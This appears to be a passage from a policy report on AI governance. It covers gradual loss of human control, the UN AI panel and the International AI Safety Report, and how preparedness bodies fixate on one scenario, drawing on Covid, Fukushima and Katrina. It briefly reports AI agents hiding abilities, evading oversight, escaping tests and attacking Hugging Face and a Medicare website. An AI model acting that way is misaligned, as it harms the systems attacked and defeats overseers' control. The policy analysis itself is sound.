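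Kulveit and colleagues also suggest wider indicators, including the share of major corporate decisions made by AI, the share of popular content it creates, and whether legislation is becoming too complex for people to follow. Comparisons between countries would help interpret these figures. The UN panel reports that employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15 per cent in relative terms, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The same technology can evidently have different effects under different institutions. The panel wants countries to update their national statistical systems and AI developers to supply those systems with more data.

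Technical staff from a crisis body could help design these measurements, though they would need to work with economists and people who know how ministries operate. Regular contact between governments could also be useful without a crisis. The routine messages that Karson and Koh propose for their channel could eventually include a yearly exchange of figures on dependence.

Verification tools would become useful once governments agreed on limits. Kulveit and colleagues think restrictions on AI's role would need international coordination, because anyone who holds back gives up some benefit and may lose out to competitors. A chip register could help check a limit on total AI computing, but checking a rule that humans must decide asylum claims, for example, would require audits inside government offices. Rival governments might refuse to admit foreign auditors, but they could still publish results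 from tests with planted errors. Hotlines and shutdown drills would contribute very little.

### Bodies that work to a calendar

Governments have dealt with slow problems before, often by committing to review the evidence on set dates, whether or not anything has happened. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which controls chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is probably the most successful example. Governments report their production and consumption of these chemicals every year. At least every four years, they review the controls using assessments by expert panels. They can vote to tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the new limits bind even governments that voted against them.

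The 1987 agreement would only have halved the use of the main chemicals by the end of the century. In 1990 governments decided to phase them out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for richer countries forward to 1996. Monitoring also exposed an unreported violation. In 2018 scientists found that the amount of one banned chemical, CFC-11, was falling more slowly than expected. They traced much of the excess to eastern China, and emissions soon dropped.

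The ozone regime did get some help from a shock when British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. The problem was also fairly easy to solve because few companies made the chemicals, substitutes were available, and scientists in any country could sample the air. People's influence over their government can't be measured in a comparable way.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, founded in 1988, has less power. It assesses research every five to seven years, and governments approve its summaries line by line. This makes it hard for governments to disown the findings later, but also lets them soften the wording. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* argues that climate and biodiversity show how assessment can spur collective action when it is both scientifically credible and politically legitimate. Global emissions have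 still risen for most of the climate panel's existence, so a respected assessment can keep a problem on the agenda without solving it.

Governments can also review each other. Under the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety, countries report about every three years on how they keep their nuclear power stations safe, then answer questions from the other countries. Under a similar convention for AI, each government could report which public decisions it has handed to AI systems and whether it could take them back. Officials would have to prepare these reports on schedule, even if there had been no crisis since the last one.

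### What the UN panel and the Safety Report have done

The UN General Assembly created its scientific panel on AI in August 2025. The panel's 40 members published a preliminary report in July 2026 and a shorter brief in September. They assess evidence without recommending policies.

The July report covers several parts of the gradual scenario, including falling wages, the concentration of AI in a few companies, and the loss of critical thinking when people let AI do their mental work. But it treats these as separate subjects, and its passage on loss of control is about AI agents that hide their abilities or evade oversight. The panel says existing evidence on how AI affects individuals and societies captures snapshots, "not the cumulative trajectory". Tracking a gradual loss of control would require evidence of that trajectory.

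The panel's mandate excludes military uses of AI, so it cannot track how much commanders come to rely on AI. Its list of possible briefs includes the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments, but not gradual loss of control.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's September brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), was a response to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It defines loss of control as the point at which people can no longer reliably steer, restrict or shut down an AI system that acts on its own. A ministry that can no longer work without AI might fit that definition. However, the passages quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* concern systems that pursue goals their users don't share. People could also gradually lose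 influence to systems that do exactly what their users ask. The brief's focus was sensible after such a serious attack, but it suggests that an incident can set the agenda even for a body designed for steady assessment.

The second major assessment is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). It is the second edition in a series that governments commissioned at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, in Britain. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated its advisers. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report, also co-chairs the UN panel. The report came out on 3 February 2026 and makes no specific policy recommendations, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

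Tanner and colleagues list labour market disruption and effects on individual autonomy among the subjects both reports cover. Both subjects are relevant to a gradual loss of control, but the two groups mainly synthesise other people's research, so they can't report a trend that nobody is measuring. The UN panel's remit also lasts only three years, and the Global Dialogue, where governments discuss its findings, is mandated to meet only once more, in May 2027. Over a decade, as in the ministry's case, both mandates could run out before AI's share of decisions looked alarming.

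Some governments want a more permanent institution. In September 2026, 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI must remain under human control. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, noted a call to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Such a trigger wouldn't require an incident, but it would be based on what AI can do. Dependence on AI could grow for years after a threshold was crossed, as more offices adopted existing systems.

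### When silence reassures

Crisis bodies could miss a gradual loss of control and also give governments false reassurance. If a government sets up an AI incident channel and receives no serious reports, ministers may conclude that AI is under control.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ministers see a 30 per cent chance that people are gradually losing control. They assume that if this were happening, the channel would carry a serious report in 80 per cent of years, and in 20 per cent of years otherwise. One year without such a report lowers their estimate to about 10 per cent, and a second lowers it to about 3 per cent. But if a gradual loss of control doesn't make incidents any more likely, the quiet years aren't evidence against it, and the estimate should still be 30 per cent.

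This false comfort would add to the harm from misplaced focus in the earlier expected-value example. It could also lead ministers to cut funding for research on a danger that never appears in the incident statistics.

Supporters can reply that a standing body could watch slow indicators as well as incidents. For example, on the same date every year, it could publish AI's share of decisions and the number of staff able to work without AI, and ministers would have to respond. It could also avoid presenting a lack of evidence as good news. The UN panel's September brief is a good example, as it neither predicts a severe loss of control nor treats the uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable.

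Indicators of gradual change can give false reassurance. The International Monetary Fund reviews most of its members' economies every year, yet its evaluation office concluded in 2011 that the Fund had given few clear warnings before the 2008 financial crisis and had mostly conveyed optimism. Governments could also manipulate an indicator. For example, if they had to show that officials sometimes overrule AI, officials could reject a few recommendations at random. The UN panel warns that adding a human reviewer does not automatically improve the outcome.

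The reply therefore works best if the people who choose and publish the indicators don't answer to the ministries they measure. It works less well if a hotline office is simply sent the figures too, because its staff will naturally deal with urgent messages first.

### Doubts about the gradual scenario

Critics doubt that people would give up their influence so quietly. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that the account by Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh include feedback that worsens the danger but leave out feedback that would slow it down. As a result, he says, both show societies sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition.

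Jedlička points out that people act on what they expect as well as on what has already happened. If customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and may cause the failure. Similarly, people who expect AI to take their jobs or weaken their vote could organise against it long before it does either. He uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in society caused by people expecting very advanced AI.

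If Jedlička is right, a gradual loss of control could still turn into a crisis. For instance, a government facing mass protests might seize data centres owned by foreign companies, and a hotline could then help prevent a wider conflict.

His argument makes a smooth decline less likely, but it doesn't show that the opposition would win. Strikes and tax revolts work because institutions need people, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need would shrink each year. Opposition would therefore have the most power in the early years, when services were improving and the danger was hardest to see.

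Economic history gives another reason for doubt. The UN panel notes that roughly 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 held jobs that did not exist in 1940. New kinds of work could again keep people economically necessary. However, future AI systems might be able to do most of the new jobs, which earlier machines could not.

Experts also disagree about how far anyone can extrapolate from present evidence. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* reports that several members of the UN panel criticised alarmist language in September 2026. One of them, Joëlle Barral, is an executive at Google DeepMind, which has an interest in the debate. Bengio distinguished between what scientists know about AI risks and what they can only plausibly extrapolate. A permanent loss of influence over decades is clearly an extrapolation.

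In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls gradual disempowerment a major problem but thinks other disasters could happen earlier and faster. If he is right, that would be a reason to build crisis bodies first. But he also says he knows of no good solution to gradual disempowerment, so governments that survived the faster dangers would still have to find one.

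## Do preparedness bodies fix on the wrong scenario?

Governments that choose to prepare for the faster AI dangers first still have to guess what those dangers will look like. Their guess affects how a new body spends its money, whom it hires and what it practises. After a few years the body may be unable to handle any other scenario. This kind of fixation has occurred in public health, nuclear safety and disaster relief.

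### How fixation starts

Fixation on one scenario often starts with the budget. Finance ministries want to know what they are paying for, so officials tie their requests to a named threat, and the money arrives with conditions. In 2005, almost three-quarters of the US Department of Homeland Security's funding for local emergency services went to programmes focused on terrorism. A fire chief who wanted better radios therefore had good reason to cite terrorism in the request.

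Once a preparedness body has settled on a scenario, its managers recruit people who understand that threat and its warning signs. These recruits write exercises about it and help choose the next recruits. Auditors measure what they can count, such as stockpiled doses or completed drills, and good figures bring in money for more of the same work. Anyone who doubts the scenario has to argue against both the experts and the audit results.

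Each of these choices can be sensible, so fixation can look the same as good priorities at the time. British health officials had strong grounds for worrying about influenza, which caused several pandemics in the 20th century and is still the biggest single pandemic threat experts can foresee.

### Britain's influenza plan

The best-documented case is British. The *Module 1 report* of the public inquiry into Covid-19 (Hallett, 2024) concluded that "the UK prepared for the wrong pandemic". The inquiry, chaired by Hallett, a retired judge, gathered more than 200 witness statements on the country's preparations.

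British planners worked with two scenarios for infectious disease. In the 2019 version, an influenza pandemic would make half the population ill and kill 820,000 people, while a new disease other than influenza would kill 200. They based the smaller figure on SARS, a coronavirus that had caused one confirmed case in Britain in 2003. By June 2023, official figures put British deaths involving Covid-19 at over 225,000, far above the SARS scenario and well below the influenza one. Officials had planned as if only influenza could cause a pandemic, even though the expert committee behind the SARS scenario had warned that it could not estimate how likely or how bad a larger outbreak would be.

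Officials thought the UK's 2011 influenza pandemic strategy could be adapted to other diseases, which they summed up as "ready for flu, ready for anything". But they also assumed that nobody could stop a new virus from spreading through the country, so they planned to cope with 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks and gave mass testing and quarantine no real place. Matt Hancock, the health secretary when Covid-19 arrived, told the inquiry that this assumption was a bigger mistake than choosing influenza. He had an interest in blaming a strategy that he had inherited and kept for 18 months. But he was probably right that officials had fixed on one response as well as one virus, since slowing the spread could also save lives in a severe influenza pandemic.

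Two exercises in 2016 gave UK officials a chance to consider how to slow a new virus that could spread as widely as influenza. In February, Exercise Alice simulated an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, with 50 confirmed cases and about 650 contacts. Participants discussed South Korea's quarantine of about 17,000 people the year before, and asked for a briefing on it and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation. Nobody took responsibility for these tasks, and the health department finished neither. In October, more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day influenza exercise. It began in the seventh week of an imaginary pandemic, so they could not practise stopping it early. According to Heather Hallett, who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, nobody in the health department or its public health agency considered the two exercises together and asked how to slow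 such a virus.

Fixation explains only part of the failure. In February 2017 ministers asked for planning based on several kinds of pandemic and for work on more radical ways to limit transmission. Officials left both out of the work plan they wrote that April, and the board in charge of the plan did not meet for a year from November 2018. The BBC's *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic* reports that the government had completed only eight of the 22 recommendations from Exercise Cygnus by June 2020. Preparations for a no-deal Brexit had also taken staff away from pandemic work, according to The Week's *Brexit, Matt Hancock and black swans*. Britain would therefore also have been badly prepared for a severe influenza pandemic in 2020.

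Some of the influenza work was still useful. Officials turned a draft law for an influenza pandemic into the Coronavirus Act of March 2020, and hospitals used masks and gloves from the influenza stockpile, although it held no gowns. Contact tracing was much harder to adapt. Duncan Selbie, who ran England's public health agency, said the agency had only ever planned for a few hundred cases. The government had to build a mass system during the pandemic.

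South Korea and Taiwan did better at the start of the pandemic. After their own outbreaks of MERS and SARS, they had built or planned laboratories, isolation facilities and contact-tracing systems, and they expanded testing quickly in early 2020. They were partly lucky that the new disease resembled the ones they had prepared for. The same investment might have looked like fixation if the next pandemic had spread through water or insects.

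### A ranking that reassured the wrong countries

In October 2019, two months before the first known Covid-19 cases, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and Johns Hopkins University published the Global Health Security Index. It scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, among other things. The United States came first overall and Britain second, and Britain had the top score for rapid response.

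*A Retrospective Global Assessment of Factors Associated With COVID-19 Policies* notes that the United States then reported one of the highest case counts per person in 2020. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score for health*, found no correlation between countries' scores and their deaths or how quickly they detected the disease. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* reached a similar conclusion about the mostly rich members of the OECD. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* reports that most published tests of the index against the pandemic found that it failed.

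Later results were more favorable to the index. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared scores with death rates in Britain and the major EU countries. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores tended to have higher death rates, with a correlation of 0.52 (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship). The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning countries with higher scores now tended to have lower death rates. Vaccination may explain part of this change, because countries that could buy and deliver vaccines quickly could prevent more deaths. But the group of countries is small, and richer ones may do better for reasons the index doesn't measure.

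Better-prepared places may also count more of their deaths. *State-level public health preparedness indices as predictors of COVID-19 mortality outcomes* (Boyce, 2023) found that early in 2020, American states with higher preparedness scores reported higher Covid-19 death rates. In the next period, higher scores on one of the paper's two indices were linked to lower excess mortality, the number of deaths above normal, which depends less on testing. The paper found no other significant links.

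The index covered many diseases, so it is not a clear case of fixation on influenza. Its weakness was that a country could score well for its laboratories and hospitals without being willing to use them early. The index also made fixation harder to notice. Hallett thinks the ranking may help explain why officials told Hancock that Britain was among the best-prepared countries in the world, when its only pandemic strategy dated from 2011.

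### Swine flu in 1976

British planners had years to settle on influenza, but a government can also fix on a scenario within weeks. In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of an influenza virus that scientists thought was related to the 1918 pandemic virus. More than 200 other soldiers there had caught it. In March President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country, and starting in October about 45 million Americans received the vaccine.

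The expected pandemic never came. In December officials stopped the campaign because some vaccinated people had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal form of paralysis. The vaccine caused about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, a risk that would have been easy to accept during a real pandemic.

In their 1978 review of the campaign, written for the US health secretary, Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg criticised officials for deciding more in March than they had to. Manufacturers needed to start making the vaccine that spring, but officials could have waited until autumn to decide whether to give it to everyone. Officials also had not said what evidence would make them change course, so the plan went ahead even after a summer without an outbreak. Albert Sabin, who had developed the oral polio vaccine, suggested storing the doses until the virus reappeared.

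### Fukushima and New Orleans

The designers of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan planned for a tsunami about 3 metres high, based on waves that reached the area after a 1960 earthquake in Chile. The plant's owner, TEPCO, raised the planning figure to 5.7 metres in 2002. In 2008 its staff calculated from a government earthquake assessment that waves could reach 15.7 metres, but managers asked for further study instead of building defences. TEPCO raised the planning figure to 6.1 metres in 2009. On 11 March 2011 waves of about 14 metres flooded the site.

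A better estimate of the wave would have helped prevent the disaster, but preparing for a long power cut from any cause could also have helped, and would have made TEPCO less dependent on guessing the wave's height. The flood knocked out nearly all the emergency generators, several of them in basements, and three reactors melted down because nobody could cool them. Japanese safety guidance had said that operators need not plan for a long power cut, on the assumption that somebody would soon restore the supply. One air-cooled generator on slightly higher ground survived, and staff used it to cool two other reactors.

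The United States had already taken some precautions of this kind. After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, regulators ordered nuclear plants to prepare for losing large areas of a site to explosions or fire, for example with portable pumps. A commission appointed by Japan's parliament concluded that the Fukushima accident might have been preventable if TEPCO had adopted similar measures. Although the US measures were planned for a single threat, they would also work after a flood, because an attack and a flood can both cut off power and cooling.

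The focus on terrorism had a worse effect on American disaster relief. In 2003 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) became part of the new Department of Homeland Security, whose grants and planning scenarios mostly concerned attacks. When Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in August 2005, federal help came late and more than a thousand people died.

However, officials already knew that a hurricane could flood New Orleans. In July 2004, about 300 of them had spent several days planning for "Hurricane Pam", a fictional storm that did so. FEMA then postponed some of the follow-up work for lack of money. The flood walls also had design faults, local evacuation plans failed many people without cars, and several of FEMA's leaders had little experience of disasters. The focus on terrorism probably did its damage by taking money and attention away from a scenario that officials already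 understood.

### Networks that found a second use

Other tools built for one threat have been useful against another. The World Health Organization has coordinated a network of influenza laboratories since 1952, and by 2020 the network had centres in more than 120 countries. Many of these laboratories began testing for the new coronavirus with the staff and machines they already had. Scientists shared the virus's genome through GISAID, a database set up in 2008 for influenza.

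The test-ban treaty's monitoring network has had two unplanned uses. Its seismic and ocean stations now send data to tsunami warning centres in Japan, Indonesia and many other countries. In March 2011 its stations for detecting radioactive particles tracked the releases from Fukushima around the northern hemisphere, and the treaty organisation shared the measurements with other international bodies.

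One reason is that the equipment was general. A seismometer records large shocks from either bombs or earthquakes, and a laboratory that can detect one virus needs little more than new chemicals to detect another. Staff also ran these networks every day, so they didn't have to restart anything when a new danger appeared.

Permission to share data mattered as much as the equipment that collected it. In December 2004 the test-ban stations recorded the earthquake that caused the Indian Ocean tsunami, but the treaty organisation had no arrangement to send its data to tsunami centres. The tsunami killed more than 220,000 people. Faster data alone would probably have saved few of them, because most of the affected countries had no way to warn people on the coast. Within a few months, governments agreed to share the data.

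In early 2020, researchers in Seattle who had collected thousands of nasal swabs for an influenza study asked to test them for the coronavirus. Officials refused, partly because the laboratory lacked the right certificate and the participants had not agreed to such tests. In late February the researchers tested some swabs anyway and soon found a teenager who had caught the virus locally, an early sign that it was spreading unnoticed. Regulators then told them to stop. The rules the researchers had broken protect patients from unreliable tests and misuse of their samples, so the conflict was real, but officials could have settled it before an emergency.

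These examples are mostly about detection. Pointing a sensor at a new danger is much easier than reusing a response. British contact tracers, for example, had a method that worked for any disease spread by close contact, but not nearly enough people to carry it out.

### Where AI bodies could fix now

Most government bodies for AI risk are only a few years old, but some of their rules and habits could already lead to fixation.

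| Current focus | Why it appeals to governments | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used in training | It is fairly easy to measure, and large amounts are hard to hide | Dangerous abilities that a developer adds after training |
| Misuse related to weapons | Governments already have experts on weapons, and rivals share an interest in keeping them from terrorists | A system that nobody is misusing but nobody can control |
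| The United States and China | They have the leading developers, and two parties can agree faster than twenty | A downloaded model that causes harm in other countries |
| Sudden incidents | A duty officer can recognise them | A slow loss of human influence |

The kind of threshold in the first row is already law in some places. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. California's law on the most advanced models uses a threshold of 10²⁶. Thresholds like these are clear, and regulators can apply them before anyone has tested the model.

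In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart focus largely on the computing used to train AI, but they describe the size of a training run as only "sometimes a proxy for risk". They suggest that an ideal agreement might instead require international approval of a safety case, a reasoned argument that a system is safe. They set this option aside because too little is known about AI safety to discuss it properly. Limits on training size also made verification methods easier to lay out, and they say the goals they chose are not necessarily the best.

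Scher and Thiergart say agreements that limit training may one day have to cover later training or the running of finished models instead, but this caution could easily get lost. Suppose governments adopt a limit on training and spend five years teaching inspectors to check it. If the agreements then had to change, the inspectors would have equipment, careers and a good compliance record tied to the old limit. A government that had learned to stay just under that limit would also have a reason to defend it.

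The institutes that test AI models could fix on weapons in a similar way. In 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and the US government asked its own institute to concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. These dangers are serious, and testers can measure them better than most others. The British institute also studies loss of control, so it is far from fixed on weapons. A clearer sign of fixation would be if it hired only people who write tests for weapons knowledge, year after year.

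If a preparedness body fixated on the US and China, that would affect who receives its warnings. Officials who run a US–China channel would practise with each other and could become good at using it, but the agent that broke into the Medicare website in June 2026 caused a problem between an American company and Australia. A body that sorts incidents by whether they concern China might decide that such a case isn't its job.

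Preparedness bodies may also fixate on the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. A body founded this year will naturally practise for agents that escape from tests, much as South Korea practised for MERS. That may work well if the next crisis is similar.

### Mandates by function

One remedy is to assign a preparedness body a task that applies across many threats. For instance, a government could ask it to find out quickly what an AI system has done, whether the cause was an accident, an attack or careless use. The UK government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, which replaced the 2011 influenza strategy, takes this approach by building general capabilities.

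It is too early to say whether this has worked in Britain, and past experience gives reason not to rely on the wording. The 2011 strategy also described its plan as flexible. In the United States, the National Response Plan of December 2004 officially covered all hazards, but most of the grant money was still for terrorism when Katrina struck. The tsunami data are better evidence for a broad mandate, because governments changed what the organisation could do with its data and the data then reached new users. A broad mandate seems to help if it comes with money and legal permission for the broader work.

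### Expiry dates and reviews

Plans can also lapse if nobody renews them. Patrick Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser to the British government, told the inquiry that important documents should carry an expiry date. Hallett agreed and recommended thoroughly reassessing the national emergency strategy at least every three years.

An ordinary review may change very little. British officials planned to "refresh" the 2011 strategy in 2018 and 2019 but intended only minor updates. TEPCO revised its tsunami estimate twice, and the estimate was still far too low. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer shows that scheduled reviews can lead to much stronger rules, but its reviewers had good measurements and the governments could vote to act on them.

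Neustadt and Fineberg's criticism of the swine flu campaign suggests a more useful kind of review, in which officials say beforehand what evidence would change their minds. The asteroid network did this in February 2025, when its committee set the probabilities at which it would notify governments again. Governments that limit training compute could agree to reopen the rule if testers found a dangerous ability in a model well below the threshold. An expiry date would put more pressure on them to revisit the rule, but could leave them without one if they failed to agree on a replacement.

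### Exercises that change midway

Organisers can disrupt an exercise so players have to notice that their plan no longer fits. RAND did this by introducing a freely downloadable rival model, which made pressure on the first developer much less useful.

Exercise Cygnus unexpectedly revealed a part of the plan that a minister would not carry out. Officials asked the health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, to approve emptying every intensive care bed in the country, supposedly to save more lives overall, and he refused. As a result, officials wrote new procedures for deciding such questions.

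In autumn 2025 Britain held a much larger exercise, Pegasus, with thousands of participants. It took them through the emergence, containment and mitigation of an imaginary outbreak, and a recovery phase was to follow in 2026. According to a statement on the UK Parliament website, the exercise was based on a single new enterovirus, but the lessons will apply to a range of diseases. This may be true, though officials made a similar claim about their influenza plans. The organisers could have tested the claim by changing how the virus spread halfway through the exercise.

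There is little direct evidence that changing an exercise midway improves the response to a later crisis. Such exercises do reveal problems, but Hurricane Pam showed that finding them achieves little if nobody funds the follow-up. The UK government (2025) planned a large national exercise every year from 2026 to 2030, with the risks still to be chosen, which would at least let it try several different scenarios. It also said each report might take up to a year to publish, so officials could be preparing the next exercise before outsiders had read about the last one.

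### A standing critic

Hallett wants governments to use red teams, meaning groups of outsiders who look for flaws in plans and advice. Many witnesses at the inquiry, including the former prime minister David Cameron, blamed groupthink for the poor preparations. Two witnesses rejected that explanation, and one reason to doubt it is that it conveniently spreads the blame. Even so, outsiders would have had less reason to defend a strategy they hadn't written.

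Britain already had something similar. Expert groups challenged parts of the national risk assessments in 2014, 2016 and 2019, and the two disease scenarios remained after all three rounds. At least one of these groups had little say in what it examined. Reviewers who are allowed to check only the details of an influenza scenario are unlikely to ask why the list doesn't include a coronavirus pandemic.

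In experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that people who sincerely disagreed prompted more original thinking in a group than people who had been told to argue the other side. A body worried about fixating on sudden AI incidents should therefore hire someone who believes gradual loss of control is the greater danger. It would also need to publish that person's objections, or managers could ignore them.

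Governments have been slow to adopt red teams. Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep 'most important' recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* reports that British ministers agreed that red teams work but avoided committing to bring them in from outside. The government planned a pilot for autumn 2025 and a broader service, run by its own science office, by autumn 2026. The Scottish Government's first step, according to its *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2026), was only a preliminary study of red teams' potential, due by July 2025. Neither plan had produced evidence of better decisions by then.

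### Ready for everything, ready for nothing

All these remedies take staff and time away from preparing for the most likely crisis. Katharine Hammond, who ran the British government's emergency planning office, told the inquiry that her office did not have the capacity to develop several pandemic scenarios. Hallett considered the lack of a coronavirus scenario a fundamental error, but accepted that no country could be fully prepared for every disease. She proposed a single national strategy covering every major emergency, which the British government later rejected as "unwieldy".

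A broad plan can also leave out who should do what. The UK government notes that its new pandemic strategy is not a plan for responding to a pandemic and doesn't set out operational roles. The government is developing separate response plans, which is sensible, but each will need some assumptions about the disease, so planners could again fix on the wrong scenario.

How many scenarios a crisis body can prepare for depends on how much work they share. A body with 60 staff might want to prepare for six scenarios, each of which needs 20 people. If the scenarios have nothing in common, it can prepare properly for only three. If it spread its staff evenly across all six, each would get ten people and the body would be ready for none of them.

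Now suppose that 12 of the 20 people do work that every scenario needs, such as answering urgent messages, examining computer records and contacting other governments. Each scenario then requires only eight specialists of its own:

12 + (6 × 8) = 60

The same body can now prepare for all six scenarios, as long as no two happen at once. If only six of the 20 jobs are common to every scenario, each scenario needs 14 specialists of its own, and the body can again prepare for only three, with 12 people left over.

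Managers will be tempted to overestimate the overlap because doing so makes a small budget seem to cover more. They can check their estimate by giving the shared staff an unfamiliar scenario and seeing how far the staff get before they need a specialist. British officials never ran this test with a coronavirus pandemic as the scenario.
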